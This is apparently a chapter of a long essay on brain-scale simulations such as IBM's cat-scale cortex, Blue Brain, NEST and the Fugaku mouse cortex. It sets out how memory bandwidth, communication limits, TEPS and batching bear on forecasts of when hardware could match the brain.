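The best-known run came in November 2009 from IBM's Almaden laboratory, where Dharmendra Modha led a team that had been enlarging a simulated cortex since 2006. By then DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding the work through SyNAPSE, a programme to develop brain-like chips. On his blog, Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, listed four runs on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers:

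| Run | Processors | Memory | Neurons | Synapses | Slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse, 2006 | 4,096 | 1 terabyte | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 times |
| Rat, 2007 | 32,768 | 8 terabytes | 56 million | 448 billion | 10 times |
| 1% of a human, March 2009 | 32,768 | 32 terabytes | 200 million | 2 trillion | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Cat, November 2009 | 147,456 | 144 terabytes | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 83 to 1,000 times |

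The speeds depend on how active the network is. For the rat-scale model, Modha (2007), in *Supercomputing 2007*, reported 9 seconds of computing per simulated second for each hertz of average firing rate. The model would therefore run 9 times slower than real time if its neurons fired once a second on average, and 90 times slower if they fired ten times a second. The program updated every neuron at each time step but did work at a synapse only when a spike arrived, which requires less computation than the other method behind the brain estimates.

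The cat-scale run used Dawn, a half-petaflop machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Each model neuron was a single point without branches. It added up its inputs, fired, and adapted its firing rate. The synapses imitated four types of channel found in the cortex, and their strengths could change with activity. The model also included the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. The team based much of the wiring on a statistical map of the cat's cortex, which gives the typical connections between kinds of cell but not the connections between individual cells in any real cat.

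The team stimulated the network with a pattern shaped like the IBM logo to see how activity would travel. The activity spread between groups of neurons much as it does in experiments on real brains. In other runs, the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as the brain does in sleep. Modha wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat" and stressed that the network was not learning the logo.

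He also estimated what a human cortex would require, at over 1 exaflop and about 4 petabytes of memory to run in real time. The speed follows from the cat-scale run, which covered 4.5% of a human cortex and ran 83 times too slowly:

0.5 petaflops × 83 ÷ 0.045 = 920 petaflops

The team extrapolated the trend in supercomputer speeds and expected such a machine in 2019, about when Legg expected one. But only 17 months earlier, Los Alamos had called cognition a petaflop problem. The two estimates of the computing power needed differ by a factor of a thousand, or 15 years at 18 months per doubling, though each group had just run a large neural simulation when it made its estimate.

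The publicity was less careful than the blog. Vu (2009), in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, a press release from IBM's partner Berkeley Lab, called the run "near real-time". CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) said IBM had "replicated the cerebral cortex of your average house cat". Weird Things' *ok, so maybe it’s not exactly the cat’s meow…* (2009) complained that technology blogs were presenting the run as a cat's brain and a possible step towards AI.

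Modha tried to correct this. Before the announcement, he said the simulation was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function" (The Kurzweil Library, *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist*, 2009). But his team had called its paper *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, and IBM's announcement described progress towards a computer with the brain's abilities, so the journalists did not invent the connection.

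### Markram's objection

Within days, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the competing Blue Brain simulation project in Lausanne, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters. In the copy that the GitHub user jbenet (2012) posted, he called the announcement a scam and the model "light years away from a cat brain".

The letter objects on technical grounds that IBM had simulated neurons as points, with trivial synapses and without the branches and detailed ion channels of real neurons. It also objects that anybody with a big enough computer could do the same. Markram wrote that several existing simulators, including NEST, could already run such a network, and that his group could do it immediately but would consider it a waste of time.

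Modha's description of the model supports the first objection, but the second was probably wrong. Ben Chandler, a researcher on a rival SyNAPSE team, told IEEE Spectrum (*The Cat Brain Cliff Notes*, 2009) that he doubted other simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory. He was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3% between processor cores. NEST's history also counts against Markram, because the team that ran a network of about this size on it in 2013 needed new data structures and had been preparing since 2009.

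Markram was not a neutral judge. His project had begun in 2005 as a partnership with IBM, and relations worsened when Modha started a competing project inside the company. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung made a similar criticism of Markram's project in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American. Seung wrote that Blue Brain's neurons were more realistic, but nobody had a wiring diagram of the cortex, so Markram also connected them by chance, wherever their branches touched. He added that Blue Brain had no clear criterion for success, and that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain.

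In *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, Terrence Sejnowski (2010) thought both models looked more like a sleeping or epileptic brain than like a cat. He pointed out that neither had senses or muscles. Both lacked the cerebellum, which organises movement, and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

Some neuroscientists defended the simulations as a test of tools. Sejnowski wrote that Modha's model was teaching researchers how to program very parallel machines, and that Markram's was teaching them how to combine many levels of biological detail. Richard Granger of Dartmouth College told IEEE Spectrum that simulations of all sizes had produced much of what his field understood, and that large ones would have to overcome problems of speed, power, scaling and parallelism. IBM's simulation won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing. It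 also helped staff at Livermore find faults in a new machine, because it used every processor and all the memory.

This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't support the headlines, because a simulator can pass all these tests while running a network that does nothing useful.

### A human brain in ten years

Markram had made a larger claim himself a few months earlier, telling the TED Global conference in July 2009 that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years". He added that if it worked, his team would send a hologram to speak at TED.

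The neurologist Steven Novella checked the promise against Moore's law in a blog post, *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009). Blue Brain had simulated one column of rat cortex, with about 10,000 neurons, on a Blue Gene machine with 10,000 processors. Markram said that each neuron needed about as much processing power as a laptop provides. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, so it would need:

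100 billion neurons ÷ 10,000 neurons per machine = 10 million machines

Supercomputers would have to double in power 23.3 times before one could do the work of 10 million, which would take 35 years at 18 months per doubling. Novella's answer was 36 years, or 24 whole doublings, which gives a date of 2045. Computers would have had to double in power every five months to keep Markram's promise.

Novella's projection started from the machine Blue Brain had. Starting from Dawn, which had about 15 times as many processors, would have brought the date forward by about six years. The amount of biological detail mattered far more than the choice of machine. If the laptop performed 10^11 operations per second, like the PC in the invented example, simulating a brain at one laptop per neuron would take 10^22 operations per second, the same as Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the electrical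 state along each neuron. Modha's model, which treated neurons as points, needed only about 10^18. Sejnowski noted that Markram and Modha both seemed to expect a human-scale simulation by 2019, but they were planning very different ones.

No one had simulated a human brain by the end of 2019. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions announced a mouse brain simulation that was one of the largest yet to use neuron models roughly like Blue Brain's. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs more than 400 quadrillion operations per second. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model covers the whole cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It divides each neuron into many compartments and calculates the voltage and the flow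 of ions in each one.

Ten million neurons is a thousand times as many as Blue Brain had in 2009, which means the number doubled ten times in a little over 16 years, or once every 20 months. Novella's assumption of 18 months was nearly right. At the same pace, a network of 100 billion such neurons would arrive around 2047. The agreement with Novella's figure is partly luck, since Fugaku is a much larger machine for its time than Blue Brain's was, and the two models differ.

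The mouse cortex was simulated at rest, with no body or task. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the run a technical milestone that gave the team confidence in building larger models, and Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, called it "only the first step". They hope to use the model to study how seizures spread and how diseases such as Alzheimer's damage networks of neurons. This is close to one of Blue Brain's original aims.

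### More synapses

Modha's team meanwhile moved on to larger networks of simpler neurons. In 2012, it simulated TrueNorth, a chip design that IBM was developing for DARPA, made up of small cores that each contain neurons and synapses. In April, a network of 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses ran 388 times slower than real time on 262,144 processor cores, according to *10^14* (Modha 2012). Its wiring between 77 regions followed the long-distance pathways of the macaque brain, and its wiring within each region was probabilistic.

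In October the team used all of Sequoia, the world's second-fastest supercomputer. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) reported in *10^14* that the network had 530 billion neurons and 1.37 × 10^14 synapses and ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Each run simulated half a second of activity in 500 one-millisecond steps and took about 13 minutes. DARPA based its target of 10^14 synapses on the human brain, but Wong and colleagues wrote that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of one.

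In a weak-scaling test, the network grows in proportion to the machine, so the run time should ideally stay the same. It stayed nearly constant from 16,384 to 1,572,864 cores. IBM also used the simulator to check the chip's design and estimate its power consumption. Modha listed separate demonstrations of character recognition and robot navigation, but the record run performed no such tasks.

The NEST run followed in 2013 on Japan's K computer, led by the neuroscientist Markus Diesmann. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) reports that the run simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on 82,944 processors, and took 40 minutes to compute one second of activity. The team connected the neurons at random. RIKEN said the run "was not supposed to provide new insight into the brain" and was meant to test the limits of the software and the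 machine.

Diesmann reasoned that if a petaflop machine could represent 1% of the brain's network, an exaflop machine could represent all of it, and hoped to have one within a decade. His calculation concerns size, and a network 100 times larger on a machine 100 times more powerful would still take 40 minutes per second. The K computer ran at about 10 petaflops, since OIST, a research university in Okinawa that took part, described an exaflop machine as a hundredfold increase. Real-time speed is a separate requirement, and scaling each run in proportion gives very different answers:

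machine needed = machine speed × slowdown × (10^14 ÷ synapses simulated)

| Run | Machine speed | Slowdown | Synapses | Needed for 10^14 synapses in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM on Dawn, 2009 | 0.5 petaflops | 83 | 8.61 × 10^12 | 0.5 exaflops |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | up to 17.6 petaflops | 1,542 | 1.37 × 10^14 | up to 20 exaflops |
| NEST on K, 2013 | about 10 petaflops | 2,400 | 1.04 × 10^13 | 230 exaflops |

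The highest estimate is nearly 500 times the lowest, a difference of about 13 years at 18 months per doubling. Dawn and K simulated networks of almost the same size, so the number of synapses cannot explain the gap. The teams used different synapse models, and probably different firing rates, and they wrote their programs for different purposes. Much of the time in such runs also goes to moving spikes between processors, which FLOPS do not measure. The simulations therefore gave another wide range of estimates to forecasters who had hoped a real simulation would settle how much hardware a brain needs.

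Exaflop machines now exist. Diesmann plans to use one of them, JUPITER at the Jülich research centre in Germany, to simulate a network the size of the human cortex. JUPITER is one of the world's five fastest computers, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had already shown that a network of this size could run on it.

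In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimated that the JUPITER supercomputer could hold 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses. But the largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. For larger networks, they had four GPUs build their share without building the rest, and measured the memory and time this took. They did not simulate any spikes in these partial networks.

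The 2025 run had less than a third as many synapses as IBM's in 2009, partly because Leonardo's operator limits the size of jobs. Each GPU held about 40 times as many synapses as one of Dawn's processors. But Golosio and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported GPU software for simulating networks of point neurons that scaled to a whole cluster and met neuroscientists' needs. One existing program handled up to 10^10 neurons on thousands of GPUs but did not store individual synapses. Around 2010, people who multiplied the number of GPUs in a cluster by the speed of each were assuming that such software would be easy to write.

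Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model of 32 areas of the macaque's visual cortex. The model had 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. Its activity resembled that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest.

### Size and ability

Size is a poor basis for ranking these networks alongside animals, though names such as "cat-scale" encouraged people to do so. The Sequoia network had about five times as many neurons as a human brain and roughly as many synapses, but it did not perform any tasks. It had only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with thousands in the cortex.

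The large brain simulations drew their connections from statistics or at random, so they resembled an untrained neural network. The network that Cireşan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits misread 35 of 10,000. A copy with random connection strengths would have the same number of neurons and connections and run at the same speed, but it would misread about nine digits in ten, because everything the network had learned was in the strengths of its connections.

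Some of these simulations did include rules by which synapses change with activity, as Modha and Markram both pointed out. But the simulated networks had no body, surroundings or goal, and so had nothing to learn from. They also ran too slowly to gain much experience. At Dawn's best speed, simulating one year of a cat's life would have taken 83 years, and simulating a single day on the K computer would have taken six and a half years.

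It is less clear how much the simplified neurons mattered. Seung wrote that a very simple model, in which a neuron takes a weighted vote of its inputs, approximates many real neurons well and fails badly for others. More detail has not produced behaviour so far either. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku has far more realistic neurons than IBM's cat simulation, but it also shows only resting activity. In 2009, according to IEEE Spectrum, nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. James Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, blamed the lack of a theory of which parts of the brain produce cognition. Modha agreed that neuroscience could not yet provide "a recipe of how to wire up a cognitive system".

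The runs show that by 2013 the largest computers could store between 10^13 and 10^14 simple synapses and pass spikes among them, though the biggest simulations ran hundreds or thousands of times slower than real time. Hall and Legg could fairly have cited this as evidence that hardware was approaching the scale of the brain. A network with random connections would not behave like an animal on a computer of any size, so the failure of these networks to do so is not evidence against Hall and Legg. Testing whether the hardware was sufficient for intelligence would have required running a network with the right connections, and nobody knew what those were.

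## Memory and communication limits

FLOPS measure arithmetic speed, but before a processor can multiply two numbers it has to get them from memory, and sometimes from another processor. Ed Porter raised this on the AGI list in June 2008, during the discussion of Roadrunner, and calculated how many processors a brain would require if memory rather than arithmetic limited speed.

### The argument over Roadrunner

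Porter assumed that the brain has 10^12 to 10^15 effective synapses, each active about once a second. (The lower figure allows for a claim that only 1% of synapses do anything.) For each event, a program has to read the synapse's stored strength, change it and write it back. A neuron's connections lead all over the brain, so these values lie scattered around the computer's memory, and the processor spends most of its time waiting for them. Porter thought that a processor could manage about 10^7 such updates a second:

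10^12 to 10^15 updates per second ÷ 10^7 per processor = 10^5 to 10^8 processors

Porter thought 10^5 processors was probably too few. The Roadrunner supercomputer ran at a petaflop, which is enough for a brain if each synaptic event takes one operation and neurons fire once a second. But it had only 12,960 PlayStation-type chips. If each chip counts as one processor, it needed 8 to 8,000 times as many.

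Memory access was also improving slowly. By Porter's figures, a PC could make about 10 million random memory accesses a second in 1999 and at most 25 million in 2008, a doubling time of about seven years. A forecaster who applies an 18-month doubling time to the whole computer is assuming that memory access improves as fast as the fastest-improving parts.

Spikes must also travel between processors, and Porter estimated that a whole brain would require 10^9 to 10^12 short messages a second. Ranger, a $60 million supercomputer in Austin with about 63,000 cores, had an unusually powerful network. Porter calculated that the network could carry about 20 billion messages a second, a fiftieth of the upper estimate, if it avoided congestion by using only a tenth of its capacity. Porter guessed that Ranger's connections were ten to a hundred times too slow for many kinds of human-level thinking,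 but still expected the machine to run programs that would be "in many ways more powerful than human".

Matt Mahoney thought the balance of processing power, memory and bandwidth was "just about right for AGI". Mahoney claimed that a PC could simulate a cubic millimetre of brain, which has about 10^9 synapses. About a million nerve fibres can enter a cube that size. At 10 bits per second each, they carry 10 megabits per second, which an ordinary office network could handle. Porter replied that a PC could update only 1 to 2 × 10^7 synapses a second in random order, so simulating each cube would take 50 to 100 PCs.

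Mahoney proposed to avoid reading memory in random order. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so a processor could store a table of the 10^5 × 10^5 possible connections within its cube, with a 1 for each connection that exists and a 0 for the rest. At one bit per entry, the table takes 1.25 gigabytes. Most entries are zeros, but the processor can read the table from beginning to end, and memory delivers data much faster in sequence than in random order.

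In reply to Mahoney, Porter accepted that this might speed up simple neural models. But a synapse can excite or inhibit, and may have both a short-term and a long-term strength, so Porter wanted at least two bytes per entry, 16 times as much memory. The table also would not have suited Porter's own AGI design, which worked by matching graphs rather than simply adding up the inputs to each neuron.

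### Operations per byte

Derek Zahn, another member of the list, argued more generally that new parallel chips did far more arithmetic per bit of memory than earlier chips, and that each core could reach only a very small memory quickly. A program could therefore benefit from their FLOPS only if it had high "arithmetic intensity", meaning it did many operations on each piece of data it fetched.

Engineers now express this as the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use to compare AI chips:

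speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Each node of Jaguar, the Oak Ridge machine that overtook Roadrunner, had two processors, a peak speed of 125 gigaflops and a memory bandwidth of 25.6 gigabytes per second, according to Bland in *Jaguar*. A program therefore had to do about five operations per byte transferred to or from memory to keep the arithmetic units busy. The simple model of a synapse requires one multiplication and one addition for each four-byte strength, or 0.5 operations per byte. It would run at about a tenth of the peak speed even if the processor read every strength in perfect order.

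Zahn drew a more optimistic conclusion from this. If fetching data takes most of the time, programmers can make their model neurons more complicated almost without slowing the simulation. On Jaguar, a model with ten times as much arithmetic per synapse would have run about as fast as the simple one. Estimates of the brain's computation that differ tenfold in FLOPS may therefore require the same machine, provided that the extra operations need no extra data.

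### The $850,000 cluster

Later that month, Porter applied the same reasoning to the cluster of 24 Dell servers in *What sort of hardware $33K and $850K buys today*. (A summary table in the post gives the price as $850 million. The servers come to $792,000 and the network to $52,000, so this is a misprint.)

A rat's cortex has an area of about 6 square centimetres. At 10^5 neurons per square millimetre and 10^4 synapses per neuron, it contains 6 × 10^11 synapses. The cluster's 3 terabytes of memory could hold five bytes per synapse. Porter called this roughly enough, although a program that records where each connection leads might need 10 or 100 times more space.

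Speed was the greater difficulty. Each server had 16 channels to its memory, and each channel allowed about 20 million random accesses a second, or 10 million updates, since an update takes a read and a write. The whole cluster could therefore make 3.8 billion updates a second. If every synapse is active once a second:

6 × 10^11 ÷ 3.8 × 10^9 = 158

Porter rounded this to 1/200 of the rat's speed. If only 1% of synapses matter, as some people claimed, the cluster would run at about half the rat's speed.

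Mahoney's sequential method looked much better. The cluster could read 192 billion two-byte synapse strengths a second in order, enough to cover all the rat's synapses in about three seconds. Porter thought this was roughly in the range of real time, but warned that gaps in the table might make it 10 or 100 times slower.

The comparison also makes the sequential method look better than it is. A program that reads the whole table processes every synapse on every pass, whether or not a spike has arrived. One pass per second updates each synapse once a second, but the network can then react only once a second. Mahoney wanted a pass every 20 to 100 milliseconds. At that rate the cluster would be 30 to 160 times too slow, and at 160 times it would do no better than with random access.

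Closing a 200-fold gap takes 7.6 doublings. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, but their memory bandwidth only 17-fold. Arithmetic speed therefore doubled every 19 months and bandwidth every 29 months. At those rates, the gap would close in 12 years if arithmetic were the limit, but in more than 18 if bandwidth were.

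### A brain on Jaguar

In November 2009, in an SL4 discussion with Luke, Mahoney considered how fast Jaguar could run a network the size of the human brain. It would have 10^15 connection strengths, or weights, and the program would go through all of them every few tens of milliseconds. A random memory access takes about 50 nanoseconds:

10^15 weights × 50 nanoseconds = 5 × 10^7 seconds

Mahoney rounded this up to 10^8 seconds, about three years, and concluded that the simulation would be 10^9 times slower than real time.

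Mahoney's estimate assumes that Jaguar could fetch only one weight at a time, but its 37,376 processors could all fetch weights at once. Jaguar made 38 billion random updates a second in HPC Challenge (2009), a competition that tests memory and networks as well as arithmetic. At that rate, going through 10^15 weights takes about 26,000 seconds, or just over seven hours. Jaguar was therefore about 500,000 times too slow, and Mahoney's estimate was some 2,000 times too pessimistic. However, the estimate was too optimistic about memory. The weights and their addresses would have filled 4,000 terabytes, but Jaguar had only 300, so most of them would have been on disk, where access is far slower.

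The detailed results for Jaguar also provide a check on Porter's estimates. According to HPC Challenge, each of 65,536 copies of the test program, about two per processor, made 11 million random updates a second in its own part of the memory. Porter had guessed 10 million per processor. Together, the copies would have made about 740 billion updates a second. When the updates had to go to any part of the machine, the total dropped to 36 billion, a twentieth as many, so Porter's concern about the network was justified and, if anything, too mild.

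The ranking by random updates was also quite different from the ranking by FLOPS. A Blue Gene machine at Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory where IBM ran its cat-scale simulation, made 117 billion random updates a second, three times Jaguar's rate, although its LINPACK speed was only a quarter of Jaguar's. The cat-scale network had 8.61 trillion synapses and ran 83 times slower than real time at best. If its neurons fired about once a second, it processed 104 billion synaptic events a second, close to the benchmark figure. The firing rate is a guess, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect from Porter's argument.

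HPC Challenge measured Jaguar's sequential memory bandwidth at 398 terabytes per second. With enough memory to hold them, Jaguar could have read all 4,000 terabytes in order in ten seconds, 2,600 times faster than in random order. A speedup that large would take 17 years at 18 months per doubling. Mahoney's post gives the bandwidth as 478 gigabytes per second, a slip for terabytes that did not affect the post's result. Bland's figures for the nodes add up to 478 terabytes per second, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory also described the machine's bandwidth in terabytes per second.

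Mahoney's estimate of a million ordinary processors, "or a few hundred Jaguars", relied on each processor reading its data in order. Each would do 10^11 to 10^12 operations per second on a table of 10^10 entries for its cubic millimetre. The estimate's two figures don't match, since a million processors would make only 27 Jaguars. The comparison table shows the plan's requirements alongside one Jaguar, assuming one byte per entry.

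| Requirement | Whole brain | One Jaguar | Jaguars needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 10^6 | 37,376 | 27 |
| Peak arithmetic, operations per second | 10^17 to 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 43 to 430 |
| Memory, bytes | 10^16 | 3 × 10^14 | 33 |
| Sequential bandwidth, bytes per second | 10^17 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^14 | 250 to 2,500 |

A Jaguar processor peaked at 62 gigaflops, so it was 1.6 to 16 times too slow for its cube. The estimate of "a few hundred" Jaguars is fair for peak FLOPS and at the low end for bandwidth. The bandwidth requirement falls to between 31 and 310 Jaguars with Mahoney's one bit per entry, while Porter's two bytes raise it to at least 500 Jaguars. At two bytes per entry, each cube's table also takes 20 gigabytes, more than twice Jaguar's memory per processor.

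The same machine was too slow by a factor of either hundreds or hundreds of thousands, depending on whether a program could keep related data together. Mahoney had a good anatomical reason to think that it could. But nobody had written such a program for a whole brain, and an AGI not modelled on the brain might have connections with no orderly spatial layout.

### Putting memory and processing together

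In 2011 Jacob Cannell attributed the von Neumann bottleneck, which Arel had also hoped to avoid, to the basic design of computers. The brain's synapses both store information and compute with it, so the brain can use nearly all of its memory at every step. A graphics card of the time could fetch only about 100 of its billion bytes of memory per clock cycle. Cannell assumed 100 terabytes for a brain, which would fill 100,000 cards that could together fetch 10 megabytes per cycle.

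A GPU goes through about a billion cycles a second, so at 10 megabytes per cycle, the cards could read the entire 100 terabytes in a hundredth of a second, fast enough to keep up with neurons. Cannell therefore thought that GPUs might run a simulated cortex at about normal human speed. They could not run it a million times faster, the speedup Cannell expected from a chip with the brain's design and the speed of electronics.

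The greater problem for the hardware forecasts was the number of cards. Hall needed 16 cards, costing $8,000, to reach Moravec's estimate. At the same price per card, Cannell's 100,000 cards would have cost $50 million. Hall's cards could do enough arithmetic, but if each had a gigabyte of memory, together they could store less than a thousandth of a byte for each of 10^14 synapses. This matters less if, as Moravec assumed, efficient programs do not have to store every synapse, but Hall's price included no estimate of memory.

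Cannell instead proposed using about 10^14 memristors. These electronic components retain a variable resistance, so they can store a connection's strength and apply it in the same place. At the price of flash memory, they would cost around $200,000. The proposal assumed a complete understanding of the brain's circuits. Critics objected that a real synapse grows towards the cells it will connect to, which a fixed component cannot do, and that building a learning method into a chip makes it harder to improve. Memristors did not arrive when Cannell had expected, and Cannell later called them overhyped.

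Chips that imitate neurons, such as IBM's TrueNorth, also remain a minor technology. Patel and Singh consider them promising but not ready for production at the scale of the leading AI models. Designers have had more commercial success with ordinary arithmetic units surrounded by fast memory on the same chip. The table uses specifications from Bland and from Patel and Singh to compare such chips with Jaguar and GPUs.

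| Hardware | Operations per byte needed for full speed | Time to read all its memory once |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar node (2009) | 5 | 0.6 seconds |
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 156 | 40 milliseconds |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 296 | 24 milliseconds |
| NVIDIA B200 | 281 | 24 milliseconds |
| Groq LPU | 2 | 3 microseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 6 | 2 microseconds |

(Jaguar's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic and the rest are for 16-bit. The Cerebras figure is for sparse arithmetic, which skips zeros.)

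Mahoney claimed in 2008 that a computer could clear its whole memory in about the time a neuron takes to respond. Jaguar was slower than that, but the claim is roughly true of current GPUs. The Groq and Cerebras chips are thousands of times faster still, much as Cannell wanted, but their memory holds much less. A Groq chip holds 230 megabytes, so running a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) takes about 576 chips. Each user then gets around 300 words or word fragments per second, ten times as many as from an H100. Ma and Patterson note that large models soon became too big for the memory on these chips, and that both companies later had to add external memory.

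### Traversed edges per second

Porter and Mahoney had to guess how fast computers could pass messages. From 2010, the Graph500 provided a standard test. A computer builds a huge random network of points and links, then searches outwards from one point until it has followed every link it can reach. Its score is the number of links it follows per second, known as traversed edges per second (TEPS). The arithmetic is trivial, so the score depends almost entirely on memory and communication.

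AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates the brain's performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS) by counting each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the estimate is 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. Sequoia, the best computer of 2014 on this measure, scored 23 trillion, which was already near the bottom of the brain's estimated range.

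AI Impacts gave two reasons for comparing brains and computers by communication rather than arithmetic. The brain seems to spend a good deal of its energy and volume on carrying signals, which suggests that communication is a bottleneck for it too. Spikes are also easier to count than "operations", because nobody knows how the brain represents its computations. AI Impacts called the result a relatively independent check on the estimates in FLOPS, but only the computer's side of the comparison is new. The brain's side still uses the synapse count, with one edge in place of one operation, so any error in the firing rate carries over.

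The test's networks also differ from the brain's network. Each point has about 32 links on average, compared with several thousand for a neuron, and the links are random. AI Impacts expected the brain's network to be somewhat easier to search because its connections are more local, and did not expect the other differences to matter much.

At 2015 prices, matching the brain's TEPS would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts assumed that a dollar would buy ten times as many TEPS every four years, and its best guess was that the cost would fall below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

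Scores have since risen well into the brain's range. RIKEN (2025) reported 204 trillion TEPS for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in June 2025, and later that year NVIDIA reached 410 trillion with 8,192 H100 GPUs in a commercial data centre in Dallas. Part of the gain came from software that lets the GPUs send messages directly to one another and group small messages together. By then the record had risen 17-fold in 11 years, doubling every two years and eight months.

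Prices have fallen much more slowly than AI Impacts expected. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that price, NVIDIA's machine costs about $16,000 an hour, and matching the brain would cost between $720 and $26,000 an hour. That is about 6.5 times cheaper than ten years earlier, whereas the trend AI Impacts assumed would have made it more than 300 times cheaper. The machine with the record score may not be the cheapest way to buy TEPS, but an alternative would have to be enormously cheaper to make up the difference.

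The same imbalance shows in the supercomputer rankings. According to TOP500 (2026), the leader in June 2026, China's LineShine, reached 2.198 exaflops on LINPACK but only 22 petaflops, 1% as much, on HPCG, a test that depends heavily on memory. That was still the best HPCG score in the world. TOP500 reported that the ten leading systems were the same in November.

### Sharing one read among many copies

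Modern AI avoids much of the memory limit by using each number many times after fetching it. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computer has to read all the model's parameters for each token. If several people are using the same model, the computer can use batching, which means reading each parameter once and applying it to everyone's text.

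Erdil's simplest model covers one GPU and short texts. The time per token is whichever is longer, the time to read the parameters or the time to do the arithmetic for all the users. The two are equal when:

number of users = bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For an H100 with two-byte parameters, this gives 296 users. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, takes up 16 gigabytes, which the GPU can read in 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's next token takes only 16 microseconds. A single user would get about 210 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. With 296 users, each would still get about 210 tokens a second, and the total would rise to about 62,000.

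This affects the 2010 forecasts because dividing a machine's FLOPS by the brain's gives the number of minds it can run only if the work is like that of the 296 users. A single copy of a brain-like program may use less than a hundredth of the machine's arithmetic capacity, while a few hundred identical copies might cost hardly more than one. Hall's figure of $25,000 to $250,000 would then be the price per copy when buying in bulk. The saving also depends on the copies staying identical, because copies that each change their own connections as they learn, as brains do, no longer have the same weights to share.

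Training gains even more from batching, because the computer can apply the same parameters to many examples at once. Ma and Patterson say the same applies when a model processes a user's question, since all the words are available from the start. Zahn said that AGI designs would have to suit chips that do many operations per byte. The neural networks behind current AI suit such chips in training, but much less when they generate text.

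### What still limits current hardware

Batching does not help with the key-value cache, the intermediate results a language model stores for all the text it has seen so far, because every user has a separate one. For Llama 2 7B, which has 13.4 gigabytes of parameters, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache would take up 68.7 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, though the model does not accept texts that long. Newer designs reduce this a good deal, but Llama 3 8B would still need a cache of 17.2 gigabytes, slightly more than its parameters. The GPU has to read each user's cache for every new token, so memory still limits this part of the work however many users there are.

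Researchers disagree somewhat about what limits speed when batches are very large. The usual assumption was that arithmetic becomes the limit, as in Erdil's simplest model. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) reports measurements in which memory bandwidth remained the bottleneck and much of the arithmetic capacity went unused. *SLIM* (2026) accepts that memory is the limit for small batches, but argues that nobody has explained in enough detail why speed stops improving with large ones. Long texts probably explain part of the difference, since Erdil's simplest model leaves out the cache.

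Adding GPUs helps only up to a point, because they have to combine their results several times in each layer of the network. In a slightly fuller version of Erdil's model, each exchange between neighbouring GPUs takes a microsecond. For Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, one H100 with enough memory would take 42 milliseconds per token. The fastest arrangement, about 26 GPUs, would take 4.2 milliseconds. Beyond that, the extra communication takes more time than dividing up the parameters saves. Porter's concern about messages between processors therefore applies to machines with thousands of times the arithmetic speed of the Dell servers.

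Chip makers have responded by adding memory and bandwidth to their chips. NVIDIA's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth. According to Ma and Patterson, the price per gigabyte of the fast memory these chips use rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025. They recommend research on stacking memory and processors on top of each other, on faster connections and on denser storage, but their recommendations don't include more FLOPS.

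## Software, training data and what researchers expected

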